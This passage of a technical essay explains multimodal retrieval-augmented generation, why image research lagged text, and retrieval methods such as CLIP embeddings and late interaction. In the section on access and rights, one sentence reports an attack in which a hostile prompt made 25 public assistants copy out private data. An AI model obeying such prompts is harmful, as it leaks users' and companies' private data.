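# Retrieval-augmented generation with images: why research lags behind text, and how to build a benchmark for it

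## How an assistant answers questions about pictures by looking things up

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model searches an outside collection and answers questions using both what it finds and what it learned in training, which is stored in its parameters. People can read, correct and replace the material in the collection without changing the model.

Before any question arrives, the system's builders cut the collection into pieces and index them so they can be searched. When a question comes in, a search tool ranks the pieces by how well they match it and returns the best few. The model then receives these pieces along with the question and generates an answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, fetched the five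 or ten best passages for each training question, and passed them to BART, a text generator with 400 million parameters.

In one of their two versions, the probability of an answer y to a question x is a weighted sum over the retrieved passages z:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The first factor is the weight the search gives a passage, and the second is the probability that the generator produces the answer after reading it. An answer that several good passages support therefore scores higher than one that a single weak passage suggests. Mei, Mo and colleagues (2025) describe a simpler arrangement in *A Survey on Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, in which the system pastes the question and all the results into one prompt and the model writes its answer from that prompt.

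RAG is useful mainly where the facts are new, rare or private. Lewis and colleagues tested it on new facts by building one index from a 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a 2018 copy, then asking who held 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands in between. They swapped the index without retraining the model. With the index from the right year, the system named the right leader about 70% of the time. With the wrong year's index, it was right 12% of the time for one mismatch and 4% for the other. Rare facts are a problem because models learn little about things that seldom appear in their training data, and Mei and colleagues point to medicine, law and finance as fields where general training data may not go deep enough. Private facts, such as a company's repair records, usually never entered the training data at all.

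### Where images come in

Multimodal RAG is RAG in which the question, the collection or the answer includes images. (Video and audio count too, but they raise separate problems.) The question includes an image when a user photographs something and asks about it. The collection includes images because some facts exist mainly as pictures. *WebQA* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who wants to know whether a park has picnic tables. One photo of the picnic area answers the question, while a text search means reading reviews in the hope that one mentions the tables. The answer can include images too. Mei and colleagues imagine an airline passenger who asks how to stow luggage and gets a graphic guide along with the text.

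The subject grew out of visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture. Most early questions asked about things the picture alone could answer, such as colours or counts. *OK-VQA* (Marino, Rastegari and colleagues, 2019) collected 14,055 questions that also need outside knowledge. *MultiModalQA* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2021) added pictures to the sources, with 29,918 questions over text, tables and images. Chang and colleagues did the same that year, with questions that crowd workers wrote from photographs or snippets of text. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2022) built *MuRAG*, which they present as the first retrieval-augmented model able to use both images and text from its collection. It beat earlier systems on both 2021 datasets by 10 to 20 percentage points. In one example, the system is asked what hangs on the White House balconies at Christmas. It finds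 a captioned photo and answers "wreaths and garlands".

The settings differ in what the user supplies and what the system searches. The photo-to-photo example below comes from *CRAG-MM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built largely on photos from smart glasses. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers, used to compare systems. The example with scanned pages is made up.

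| The user supplies | The system searches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A photo and a question | Text | A photo of a teddy bear, and a question about which American president the toy recalls. Wikipedia supplies the answer, Theodore Roosevelt (Marino and colleagues). |
| A typed question | Pictures | At which of two festivals, one in Austria and one in Japan, does a castle stand in the background? Photos of both settle it: the Austrian one (Chang and colleagues). |
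| A photo | Other pictures | A photo of a skyscraper matches a stored picture of 8 Spruce Street in New York, whose entry names the architect, Frank Gehry (Wang and colleagues). |
| A typed question | Scanned pages with charts | "Which region's sales fell last year?", put to scanned annual reports in which only a bar chart holds the figures. |

Scanned pages have their own row because layout, tables and charts carry part of their meaning. *Ask in Any Modality* (Abootorabi, Zobeiri and colleagues, 2025) describes search models that work on the image of the whole page without extracting its text.

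Real questions often run through several of these settings in one go.

### One question, step by step

Wang and colleagues give "can the dryer be used in Europe" as an example of a question about a photo of a dryer. They class it as a reasoning question, meaning that the system has to find facts and draw a conclusion from them because it cannot simply look up the answer.

Suppose the dryer is in a shop in Seoul, its maker built it for the Korean market, and the person asking is about to move to Berlin.

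The system must first find the object that the question refers to. A user with a photo can write "the dryer" instead of naming the machine, so the system has to match those words to a region of the image. A shop floor may hold a row of white front-loading machines, half of them washers, and if the system picks a neighbouring machine, every later step concerns the wrong appliance. The photo may also have faults with no real counterpart in typed text. Wang and colleagues list poor light, blur, an object partly outside the frame, an obstruction such as a finger, and a tilt of more than ten degrees. They asked for one of these faults in 15% of the smart-glasses photos. All three commercial assistants they tested in September 2025 scored worse on faulty photos, and poor light and obstruction were the hardest conditions.

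The assistant next needs to identify the dryer's model, because the voltage depends on it. One way is to match the photo against labelled pictures using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, arranged so that related items lie close together. Lewis and colleagues measured the closeness of a question and a passage by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The same kind of comparison works between pictures. Wang and colleagues converted 68,000 pictures into embeddings with CLIP, a model trained on images and text together. Their baseline system does the same to the user's photo, fetches the 30 nearest pictures and discards those below a similarity threshold. Each remaining picture is linked to a name and a record of facts.

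This step often fails. The collection contained 93.4% of the objects that the questions asked about, but searching with the whole photo found the right one in only 51.9% of cases. The embedding of a whole photo also reflects the floor, the customers and the machines on either side. Cropping the photos by hand raised the figure only to 58.0%, so most of the loss must come from the matching itself.

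Distractors, items that resemble the right one but don't answer the question, make matching harder. Wang and colleagues deliberately added up to 30 of them for each photo used in one part of the benchmark. They also removed the users' own photos from the collection so that the system could never succeed by finding an identical file. For the Seoul dryer, the worst distractor would be the European version, which has the same door and control panel but a different electrical rating on a plate at the back. A typed model number distinguishes the two, but a photo of the front may not. Confusing them is especially harmful because it turns the correct answer into its opposite.

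Once the system has a name for what is in the photo, it can search for text. In the baseline of Wang and colleagues, a model with 11 billion parameters takes the photo, the question and the matched names and rewrites the question so that it makes sense without the photo. Human annotators did the same when they built the collection, turning "who wrote this book" into "who wrote the Martian". For the dryer, a good rewrite would be something like "voltage and frequency rating of model such-and-such". Some earlier systems reviewed in *Retrieving Multimodal Information for Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead converted the photo into a caption, a list of objects and any legible lettering, and searched directly with that. A caption such as "white appliance in a shop" leaves out the model number.

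Some bad rewrites are easier to notice than others. If the rewrite leaves out the specific object and becomes a question about whether a dryer will work in Europe, the search may return travel advice about hair dryers, and a person reading the results would spot the problem. If it names the European twin, the search returns the correct page for that machine, and nothing afterwards reveals the error. A user can also type the wrong model number, but that mistake is their own and they can see it on the screen.

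To judge the text search on its own, we compare its results with the gold evidence, meaning the items in the collection that the benchmark's makers marked as needed for the answer. The dryer question would have two such items, a page with the machine's electrical rating and a page about the European electricity supply. Recall at k is the share of the gold evidence that appears among the first k results. If the rating page comes third and the supply page fortieth, recall at 10 is one half and recall at 50 is one.

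Text search works better than image search. On a fact-checking dataset, the system built by Lewis and colleagues ranked an article from the gold evidence first for 71% of claims and in the top ten for 90%. Wang and colleagues estimate that the first 50 results of their web search contain the needed facts for 88.6% of questions. The comparable figure for matching whole photos is 51.9%. If image and text search failed independently and the model could recognise nothing unaided, only about 46% of questions would reach the last steps with the right object and the right facts. Models do recognise many objects without help, so the real loss is probably smaller, but most of it would still occur before the text search begins.

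The system then has to compare the two power supplies. Korean appliances run on 220 volts at 60 hertz, and the European supply is nominally 230 volts at 50 hertz. Comparing only the voltages would lead to the answer yes, but the right answer is no because the frequencies differ. According to LG's *How can I use a produce purchased overseas?*, a help page about washer-dryers, a machine in the wrong electrical environment can become noisy or malfunction. LG's page on dryers, *Is it possible to use the dryer in both Korea and overseas?*, rules out use in another country unless the machine has passed that country's safety tests.

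The model can also get the voltage wrong when the question is typed, but a photo adds a second source of evidence that may conflict with the retrieved text. The model may misread a small 60 on a barely visible rating plate as a 50. Or the plate may be legible and correct while the retrieved page describes the look-alike, and the model has to choose between them. The baseline's prompt also lists the names of all the look-alikes that passed the threshold, with facts about some of them, and an instruction to use these only when they clearly refer to the object in the photo. To follow that instruction, the model has to recognize the object, which is what the search was supposed to do for it.

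Finally, the model gives its answer. It helps to know its closed-book answer, the one it would have given without searching. For the dryer, "no" is a decent closed-book guess about any large appliance from another continent, so a correct reply is weak evidence that the system identified the machine.

Search helped some models on Wang and colleagues' questions. GPT-5 Mini answered 37.4% correctly without search, 39.3% with image search and 48.7% with both image and web search, and its share of wrong answers fell slightly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained nothing from the two searches together, answering 30.9% correctly without search, 24.5% with image search and 30.7% with both. Its share of wrong answers rose from 40.2% to 54.0% with image search and 68.4% with both, while its "I don't know" replies fell from 28.9% without search to 0.9% with both. Wrong answers had mostly replaced the "I don't know"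 replies, which for the person in the Seoul shop would mean paying to ship a dryer that may not work.

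## How much less research there is than for text, and why

In Wang and colleagues' tests, matching a photo to the right object failed far more often than finding the right web page. Until recently, few researchers worked on this matching step, even though it is the harder half of the problem.

*A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025) covers 128 studies, each assigned one main domain, and six of them (4.69%) were classed as multimodal. Knowledge-intensive tasks made up 27.34%, open-domain question answering (factual questions put to a large general collection) 15.62%, and software engineering 10.16%. Brown, Roman and Devereux searched four digital libraries and a bibliographic index for the words "retrieval augmented generation" and found 4,721 records. They removed duplicates, papers from outside the period January 2020 to May 2025,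 and papers with too few citations, which left 202. Screening and full reading reduced these to 128.

The citation filter probably distorts this figure most. Brown and colleagues required 30 citations for papers up to 2024 and 15 for papers from 2025, as counted on 13 May 2025. The filter removed 2,867 of the 3,069 remaining records, about 93%. A paper that appeared in February 2025 had three months to gather 15 citations. Work on images grew late, so the filter probably removed a larger share of it than of work on text. Brown and colleagues list this citation lag among the limits of their review.

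The review's percentages also miss some multimodal work because each study gets only one label. For example, one system splits financial reports along their headings and tables, using a model that processes both the look and the text of a page, but its natural label is finance. Brown and colleagues kept secondary tags, including a multimodal one, but left them out of the percentages. They also required the final output to be text. This excludes systems like Re-Imagen, which retrieves captioned pictures to generate new ones and which Zhao and colleagues included in their 2023 survey of multimodal retrieval.

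So 4.69% is probably too low, but the share would still be under one in ten with twice as many multimodal studies. Of the other 122 studies, 13 are about software engineering rather than ordinary prose.

Zhao and colleagues instead gathered papers on retrieval that involves something other than plain prose and counted them by type of material.

| Material | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tables, databases and networks of linked facts | 55 | 38% |
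| Code | 33 | 23% |
| Images | 23 | 16% |
| Audio | 20 | 14% |
| Video | 14 | 10% |

Images came third in number of papers, well behind tables and code. Zhao and colleagues' table has no row for text-only papers, so it gives no ratio of images to text, although they remark that most retrieval-augmented methods retrieve text. They took papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics, and added relevant ones from the top three pages of Google Scholar results, so they could easily have missed papers from computer vision conferences.

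Surveys of RAG also focus more on text than on images. Abootorabi and colleagues (2025) knew of more than ten surveys on RAG but only one, by Zhao and colleagues, on multimodal RAG. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation and Understanding in Vision*, Zheng, Weng and colleagues (2025) listed eleven earlier surveys, of which six dealt with language and one with several media, though they omitted the one by Zhao and colleagues. They judged that multimodal use "remains in its early stages".

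General surveys of retrieval-augmented generation give images only a few paragraphs. *A Survey on Retrieval-Augmented Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) has one late subsection on them, which is reasonable for a survey of text generation. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also has only one, though its title doesn't limit it to text. In October 2026, *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, V and colleagues) still listed multimodal retrieval as a direction for future work, although a great deal of work on it already existed.

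### Work under other names, and the growth since 2025

A search for "retrieval augmented generation" will miss a good part of the research on images, because the researchers called it something else.

The research closest to RAG with images is visual question answering with outside knowledge. *OK-VQA* came out in 2019, a year before Lewis and colleagues coined the term RAG. In 2022 Lin and Byrne built RA-VQA, one of the systems in Zhao and colleagues' survey that turn a photo into words and search with them. For each document it retrieves, it generates an answer from that document and the question, so it is a RAG system though it isn't labeled as one. Other teams built captioning systems that look up the names of people and places in a news article before describing its photo, chatbots that retrieve a picture to ground a reply, and translation systems that look up pictures for individual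 phrases.

Zhang (2025), in *Roles of MLLMs in Visually Rich Document Retrieval for RAG*, traces cross-modal retrieval, the matching of words with pictures, to systems from 2013 such as DeViSE, which placed pictures in a space of word meanings. (MLLMs are multimodal large language models, which take in images as well as text.) Researchers in document understanding worked separately on forms, invoices and scanned pages. Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Multimodal Document Intelligence*, list a 2016 survey on finding documents. The newest term is "visual search agent", meaning a model that plans several searches by itself. *CrossModalQA* (2026) describes recent agents that split up a complex question, choose among search tools and adjust later searches based on earlier results.

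Text research has the same naming problem. Brown and colleagues complain that people use "RAG", "retriever-reader" and "retrieval-augmented LLMs" interchangeably, and open-domain question answering was a busy field before 2020. A fuller count would therefore find more research on both text and images. The increase would probably be larger for images, since much of that work came from computer vision researchers who had no reason to use a term from language processing, but no count in these surveys can confirm this.

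The growth is easier to document. *Scaling Beyond Context* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares 48 methods for RAG over documents with tables, charts and figures, seven from 2024 and 41 from 2025. Thirty search only images of the pages, and the other 18 combine images with text. Yan and colleagues, who follow the literature up to 25 August 2026, list at least fifteen benchmarks from 2025 and at least nine from 2026 for searching such documents. Half of the sixteen earlier surveys they compare with their own appeared in 2025 or 2026. They say the task went from a niche to a central concern in two years.

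We can't use these lists to update the 4.69% figure, because they cover only one branch of the subject and don't include a matching count of text papers. Brown and colleagues also saw a sharp rise in RAG papers of all kinds in 2024, so the share of image work may have risen much less than the number of image papers.

The growth has also been uneven, with most of it in typed questions over scanned pages, by far the most studied setting. Researchers have worked steadily on questions about a photo that are answered from text, under the name visual question answering, and Zheng and colleagues list four such benchmarks from 2019 to 2023.

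There seems to be much less research on typed questions that only a photograph can answer. *WebQA* included some in 2021. Zheng and colleagues class three image benchmarks under RAG, and the one with the largest collection, Visual-RAG, has 103,824 images but only 400 questions. A handful of systems have been built specifically to match a photo against other photos.

Document-search questions that contain a picture are also rare. Yan and colleagues describe typed questions as the standard setting for document search and treat questions with pictures as an extension. *MRMR* (2025) introduced a set of expert-level questions that mix text and images, and described it as the first such set to require in-depth reasoning.

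Systems that can move between settings seem to be the least common. According to *RAGOps* (2025), most existing solutions fix the input and output types in advance, such as text in and images out. But the dryer question requires matching a photo to a photo, then running a typed search over web pages.

### Why text came first

Surveys list obstacles to research with images but do not estimate how many papers each one prevented. Here, a "documented" obstacle is one that someone has shown to exist. The claim that it led to less research is always an inference, and for some obstacles a weak one.

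The simplest explanation is that text researchers could start at once. Lewis and colleagues needed a copy of Wikipedia, which was free, and existing question sets. Later teams reused the same material. Brown and colleagues found about 343 datasets in the 128 studies they reviewed, but a few recur often. Natural Questions, which has 323,045 examples, appears in 27 studies, HotPotQA in 26, Wikipedia in 19 and TriviaQA in 18.

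By 2017 researchers already had 330,000 images in MS-COCO and 1.1 million question-answer pairs in VQA v2. But they mostly lacked sets of questions that came with a collection to search and a record of which items in it held the answers. Abootorabi and colleagues describe the workaround, which is to combine an image dataset with a text dataset. In late 2025, *MRMR* noted that most multimodal RAG benchmarks still graded only the answer and did not label the evidence.

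Natural Questions seems to be popular partly because so many researchers work on text, so its popularity can't fully explain why they do. But text did have a head start, which reinforces itself because a new method needs scores on the datasets that everyone else reports. The difference in the supply of datasets is documented, and it is a good explanation for the research gap up to about 2023. It no longer explains the gap for scanned pages, since OpenDocVQA alone offers 43,470 questions over 206,270 pages, but it still partly explains the gap for photographs.

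A second group of reasons has to do with captions. If software can turn a chart into a paragraph, a company with a working text search has little reason to build anything else. According to Zhang, production systems usually have a model describe figures and page regions and write out tables as text, then run an ordinary text search over the results. Engineers can draw on decades of work on indexing and evaluation, replace one part at a time, and read the captions when something goes wrong. Captioning also doesn't make users wait longer for an answer, because the model processes the images beforehand.

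Searching captions instead of images also works well enough to discourage work on alternatives. In *ReGround* (2026), where the task is to find the figure or table that a peer reviewer's comment is about, searching captions alone worked nearly as well as searching images together with their captions for figures, but not for tables. Benchmarks may also overstate how well captions work. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (2026) points out that a caption or nearby paragraph may answer a question that was meant to require the image. A caption-based system can then score well on a supposedly visual test, which leaves researchers with little sign that there is a problem to solve.

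However, Zhang notes that captions of charts and diagrams often leave out exact numbers and relationships, and that captioning a large archive takes a lot of computation before anyone has asked a question. In *IRPAPERS* (2026), text search and page-image search each found papers that the other missed. Gao and colleagues' comparison also suggests that captions have not met the whole demand, since 30 of its 48 methods skip them.

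Captioning may explain the low count of multimodal RAG papers better than it explains any shortage of research. A system that captions pictures and searches the captions is multimodal RAG by the definition used here, but its builders may think of it as a text system for medicine or finance, and a reviewer who could give it only one label would probably agree. The practice of converting images to text is thoroughly documented. Its effect on research is a reasonable inference, which holds more for companies than for researchers.

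The arrival of better models is the most convincing explanation for when the research grew. CLIP, which early multimodal systems used to make embeddings, dates from 2021, only a year after Lewis and colleagues' paper. But Zhang cites findings that CLIP and similar models embed text less well than specialised text models do. That is a serious weakness on scanned pages, where much of the content is text. From about 2024, researchers began making embeddings with multimodal language models instead, as in the page-search systems DSE and ColPali. Of the 48 methods in Gao and colleagues' comparison, 24 use Qwen2-VL or Qwen2.5-VL, models from 2024 and 2025 that anyone can download.

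Researchers seem to have needed only usable joint retrievers that were free to download. Chen and colleagues' *MuRAG* searched images and text together in 2022, so the idea was already available, but it was a single system and a large research group at Google built it. Joint retrievers are still not very good, so researchers do not seem to have been waiting for good ones. On MM-BRIGHT, a benchmark of demanding questions that can include images, the best multimodal retriever in *BRIDGE* (2026)'s comparison scored 27.6, while a text-only one scored 32.2, on a scale that rewards relevant items near the top of the results.

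Models that read the retrieved images also improved late, and they need to improve more. In *MAVIS* (2025), a benchmark that checks whether the sources a model cites support its answer, systems that retrieved text scored between 66.7% and 73.4%, while systems that retrieved images scored between 17.0% and 53.1%. The late arrival of capable models is the best-supported of the six inferred reasons, because the models' dates are documented and fit the growth in research. It is no longer a reason to do little research on page search. Models still have trouble reading images, but that is now as much a reason to do the research as to avoid it.

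The number of tokens needed to read page images is often given as a reason for the gap, but it explains less than it seems to. Gao and colleagues estimate that a scanned page takes about 1,000 visual tokens, the units in which a model processes an image. At that rate, the three document benchmarks they compare run from 21 million to 206 million tokens, while models accept between 128,000 and a million at a time. This is a good reason to search the pages before reading them, but it applies to text too. The Wikipedia text that Lewis and colleagues searched ran to some two billion words, which no model could read at once either. Once the search has picked out ten pages, reading them as images takes about 10,000 tokens, which is more than they would take as text but far below the models' limits.

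Storage is a better explanation for the gap in research. Many tools for page images keep a separate embedding for every small patch of the page, so that a question can match a single cell of a table. Yan and colleagues treat the trade-off between accuracy and resources as central, because the most accurate design also determines the size of the index and the computation each search needs. If each page has about 1,000 patches, a collection of 206,000 pages needs 206 million embeddings. That is about ten times as many as Lewis and colleagues stored for 21 million passages, at one embedding per passage, although the page collection has only about a hundredth as many items. Patch embeddings usually contain fewer numbers, which narrows the difference in disk space, and several recent methods aim mainly to shrink these indexes.

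These costs are well documented, but they only weakly explain the shortage of papers, because research collections are small. Most of the collections in Yan and colleagues' table hold fewer than 25,000 pages, which a university laboratory can index. Cost has more likely held back companies with millions of pages, and it still matters for them.

Access and rights are the hardest explanation to assess. A project that wants an open, lasting collection has to find images it may redistribute, avoid depending on a commercial image search that its owner can change or close, and decide how to handle strangers' faces. The effect is clearest in *Structure-Aware Multimodal Retrieval Under Data Scarcity, Privacy Constraints and Out-of-Domain Content* (2026), which tested search over the figures in 29 private books from three domains. Other people can run the published code on their own material but cannot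 reproduce the results. *FATHOMS-RAG* (2025) avoided the problem by building its 93 questions on eight research papers, all under a licence that permits reuse. The licence requirement may have kept the collection small, but that is a guess.

Text also has rights and privacy problems. Publishers own books and newspapers, and company documents are as private as company photos. Brown and colleagues describe an attack in which a hostile prompt made text-based assistants copy out their private data. It worked on all 25 publicly used assistants, in at most two queries. Research on text continued anyway, probably because text researchers could fall back on Wikipedia, which is large, free and general. Wikipedia is less useful for image research because its pictures are much patchier than its articles. Harm to reproducibility is documented in at least one case, but the claim that rights or the identification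 of people reduced the number of studies is only an inference. Newer models do not remove any such effect.

The last reason is measurement. Brown and colleagues found that scores based on word overlap with a reference answer still dominate. Measures made for images, such as CIDEr, which compares a generated caption with captions that people wrote, appear in only a few specialised studies. Brown and colleagues also note that no benchmark suite covers the different kinds of material together. Abootorabi and colleagues counted about 60 metrics in multimodal work, taken from image captioning, text generation and search. With so many in use, two papers on the same problem can easily have no score in common, which slows research.

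The lack of suitable metrics for some multimodal RAG tasks looks more like a result of the small amount of research than a cause of it. Most multimodal RAG produces text, and a grader can check an answer like "Frank Gehry" whether the system found it in a photo or a paragraph. Recall at k works on pictures as it does on passages, provided someone has marked the gold evidence, and Yan and colleagues report that document search relies on recall and similar ranking scores. Text metrics do fall short when the grader has to check whether a picture supports a claim, or when the answer itself contains pictures, and this gap is documented and continues. But text-only RAG hasn't settled its own metrics either, and researchers have still published thousands of papers on it.

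## How systems search with images and for images

A benchmark has to be fair to systems that search in different ways. One system might convert every image in the collection to text before any question arrives, while another compares the user's photo directly with stored images. If the benchmark's makers release the collection only as extracted text, the second system has no images to search. If they release only image files, the first system's score will depend partly on how well it extracts text.

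### The text route

On the text route, the system converts images to text while it builds the index. Optical character recognition (OCR) software extracts any printed words, and a multimodal model can describe the rest of the image. The system then searches the resulting text. Keyword search ranks items by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight, usually with a formula called BM25. Embedding search ranks them by how close their meaning is to that of the question.

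Mahata, Tendle and colleagues (2026), in *MIDR*, built an elaborate version at Bloomberg for reports, filings and similar documents. GPT-5.1 first identifies a document's type, subject and main names from the text of its first five pages. It then receives each page as an image, along with the extracted text and these details, and writes summaries of tables and charts, key phrases, topic labels, and pairs of questions and answers that the page supports. A second call checks the draft against the page, and a third rewrites only the statements that the second found unsupported or inconsistent. The third call was needed on 9.6% of pages overall, but on 52.3% of the human resources pages.

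The system indexes all this beside the original text. When a question comes in, it runs a keyword search and an embedding search and merges the two rankings. No model processes images at that point. For the question "Which region's sales fell last year?", the search doesn't have to match the bar chart itself, because the model may already have written a very similar question for that page.

Mahata and colleagues measured the results with nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which rewards a search for putting relevant pages near the top. If rel_i is the relevance grade of the page in position i, then

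DCG@k = Σ rel_i / log₂(i + 1), summed over positions 1 to k

nDCG@k = DCG@k / (DCG@k of the best possible order)

When a question has only one relevant page, nDCG@10 is 1 if the search ranks that page first, 0.5 if third, 0.29 if tenth and 0 if lower. An average of 0.62 therefore doesn't mean that the search succeeded on 62% of questions.

They tested on ViDoRe V3, a benchmark for finding pages in visually complex documents. On its five English fields, with 1,489 questions over 12,968 pages, keyword search on the extracted text averaged 0.5057. Adding embedding search on the same text raised this to 0.5737, and adding everything GPT-5.1 had written raised it to 0.6219. Most of this last gain came from the generated questions and answers, which reached 0.6200 without the other additions.

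When Mahata and colleagues repeated the indexing without showing the model any images, the average fell by 0.0113, about a quarter of what the generated text had added. Most of the benefit therefore came from rewriting words that OCR had already captured. This is partly because about 45% of the benchmark's English questions have their evidence in plain text.

The text route fails when the extraction is wrong or incomplete. According to *Retrieval or Representation?* (2026), better transcription alone closes most of the gap that researchers had blamed on keyword search. Some of the low scores for text search on scanned pages may therefore come from poor OCR rather than from the search method. Benchmark makers can reduce this problem by publishing one good transcription for everyone while still letting teams use their own.

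Descriptions can also make results worse. In *TSG Suggester* (2026), a system that recommends troubleshooting guides for cloud outages, adding image captions to the text lowered performance substantially. Mahata and colleagues saw a smaller effect: their English average rose by 0.003 when they removed the chart summaries. They suspect that stock phrases about rising or falling trends match too many unrelated pages.

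Before the system could answer any questions, indexing took 2.1 model calls and about 8,000 tokens per page, or 23 seconds if the calls ran one after another. At that speed, indexing all 16,867 pages in the test, including the French ones, would take about four and a half days, although calls can run in parallel. Quality also depends on the model. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, scored 0.046 below the best model on the English pages. On the French pages it scored 0.298, compared with 0.534 for GPT-5.1.

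### One embedding per item

The second method skips the description and turns each image or passage directly into one embedding. CLIP does this with two networks, one for pictures and one for text, whose outputs have the same length and share one space. A typed question can then land near a photograph. The system compares a question's embedding q with an item's embedding d by the cosine of the angle between them:

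cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of products that Lewis and colleagues used, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the two lists' lengths. The resulting score ranges from −1 to 1. The system either computes it for every item or uses an index that finds the nearest items approximately, then returns the k items with the highest scores.

Nothing in this formula puts a photo of a dryer near the word "dryer". That comes from contrastive training, in which the model sees a batch of matching pairs, such as photos with their captions, and learns to tell the right partner from the others. For a question q with the right item d⁺, the usual loss, which Zhang identifies as InfoNCE, is

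L = −log [ exp(cos(q, d⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(q, d)/τ) ]

The sum runs over the right item and all the wrong ones in the batch, and τ is a small constant that magnifies differences between cosines. Suppose τ is 0.1, the right item has a cosine of 0.8, and two wrong items have 0.6 and 0.2. The fraction is then 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the closer wrong item also reaches 0.8, the fraction drops to 0.50 and the loss rises to 0.69, so training pushes that item away much harder. Builders therefore look for wrong items that resemble the right one to use in training.

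Some of these supposedly wrong items are right. For *OmniEVIE*, a retrieval model from Tencent, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a multimodal model check the 1,551,270 wrong items collected for training on document pages. Of these, 14.4% contained all or part of the evidence, and training on them would have taught the retrieval model to avoid good pages. Benchmark makers who add distractors also risk including pages that contain the evidence.

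A single embedding is limited because it has to represent a whole page, or a whole shop floor with several machines. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite earlier mathematical work showing that, when embeddings have a fixed length, a large enough collection contains combinations of items that no question can bring to the top of the results. More training data doesn't remove this limit.

Retrieval also depends heavily on what the system embeds. *mRAG* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared formats for the user's query and for the items in the collection, using EVA-CLIP, a version of CLIP. The test used 5,000 questions from InfoSeek and 4,750 from Encyclopedic-VQA, two sets of questions about photos with answers in Wikipedia articles. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the right article was among the first five results.

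| User's side | Collection's side | InfoSeek | Encyclopedic-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | Photo | 77.8 | 75.9 |
| Photo | Photo and article text | 81.6 | 80.7 |
| Photo and question | Photo and article text | 76.9 | 77.2 |
| Photo and generated caption | Photo and article text | 82.4 | 80.8 |
| Photo | Generated caption | 52.2 | 41.2 |
| Generated caption | Generated caption | 32.3 | 25.9 |

Replacing both photos with captions eliminated more than half of the successes. This comparison puts the text route at a disadvantage, because a small two-billion-parameter model wrote the captions and EVA-CLIP, rather than a specialised text model, embedded them. There is still reason to expect some loss, because two captions of the same building can mention different things, and neither may mention the feature that identifies it.

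All the figures are probably higher than they would be in practice. To save computation, Hu and colleagues cut the two collections from 100,000 and two million articles to 50,000 each, which removed many potential distractors. CRAG-MM's image search found the right object only about half the time.

Adding the user's question to the photo can improve or worsen retrieval, depending on the model. When Hu and colleagues added the question's embedding to the photo's, ordinary CLIP's score on InfoSeek fell from 73.6% to 27.2%, with a collection that included both photos and article text. GME, a retriever made from a multimodal language model, takes in the photo and question together, and its score rose from 62.3% to 81.5%. A question such as "Who designed this?" has no information about the building, so adding its embedding may only make the photo's embedding less specific. A benchmark should supply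 the photo and question separately and let each system decide how to use them.

Newer models make the shared space more practical. IBM's *Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026) can search text indexes that a company has built with IBM's matching text model, so the company can add page images without re-embedding its text. Google's *Read the EmbeddingGemma 2 technical report* (2026) introduces a compact multimodal model that embeds its different inputs in a single space. Mahata and colleagues' system used its predecessor, a text model, to make embeddings.

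### Many embeddings per item

Late interaction keeps a separate embedding, or vector, for each small patch of a page image. The model also produces one for each token of the question. The question and the page meet only after the model has encoded both, which explains the word "late". The system scores a page with a formula called MaxSim:

score(Q, P) = Σ_i max_j (q_i · p_j)

For each question vector q_i, the system finds the page vector p_j that matches it best, and then it adds up these best matches.

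Suppose a question has two vectors, q₁ = (1, 0) for "sales" and q₂ = (0, 1) for "Asia". A page has three patches: p₁ = (0.8, 0.6), the chart's title; p₂ = (0, 1), the label under one bar; and p₃ = (−1, 0), a photo of the board of directors. The dot products of q₁ with the patches are 0.8, 0 and −1, so its best match is 0.8. The dot products of q₂ are 0.6, 1 and 0, so its best match is 1. The page's score is the sum of these best matches, 1.8, and the photo does not lower it.

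A competing page has three identical patches, all (0.6, 0.8), each vaguely about both subjects. It scores 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 and ranks below the right page. If the system instead averages the vectors on each side and compares the averages by cosine, the competing page ranks first, with 0.99 against 0.61, because the photo of the board drags down the right page's average. Averaging is a crude way to make a single embedding, and a trained model does better, but it still has to fit everything into one list of numbers.

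Because MaxSim matches each question vector to its best patch, the system can also draw a box around the matching region and pass only that region to the model that writes the answer. In an example from Wang, Wen and colleagues, their system picks out the table row labelled "DK" for a question about Denmark.

One weakness is that almost every question vector has a mediocre match even on an unrelated page. On ViDoRe V3, Wang, Wen and colleagues measured an average best match of 0.393 on unrelated pages and 0.694 on relevant ones. For a question with 20 vectors, an unrelated page would score nearly 8 points and a relevant page about 14. Their model adds a bonus to matches above 0.38 and gives more weight to the more informative question vectors. Together, these changes raised its average over 190 tasks only from 59.71 to 60.06.

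Late interaction also seems to help more with pages than with photographs. Wang, Wen and colleagues compared OmniEVIE with a single-embedding model built on the same network, WeMM-Embedding-4B. OmniEVIE scored higher on visual documents (84.02 against 82.04) but lower on images (78.09 against 80.84). But on Tencent's own tests of matching photos with photos, it beat a larger single-embedding model, 96.5 to 94.1. Outsiders can't check these last results because the report doesn't identify the data.

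### What the extra embeddings cost

*ColPali* (2024), which made late interaction popular for page images, stores 1,024 patch vectors and six extra vectors per page. Each vector has 128 two-byte numbers, so a page takes 1,030 × 128 × 2 = 263,680 bytes and a million pages take about 246 GiB (1 GiB is 2³⁰ bytes).

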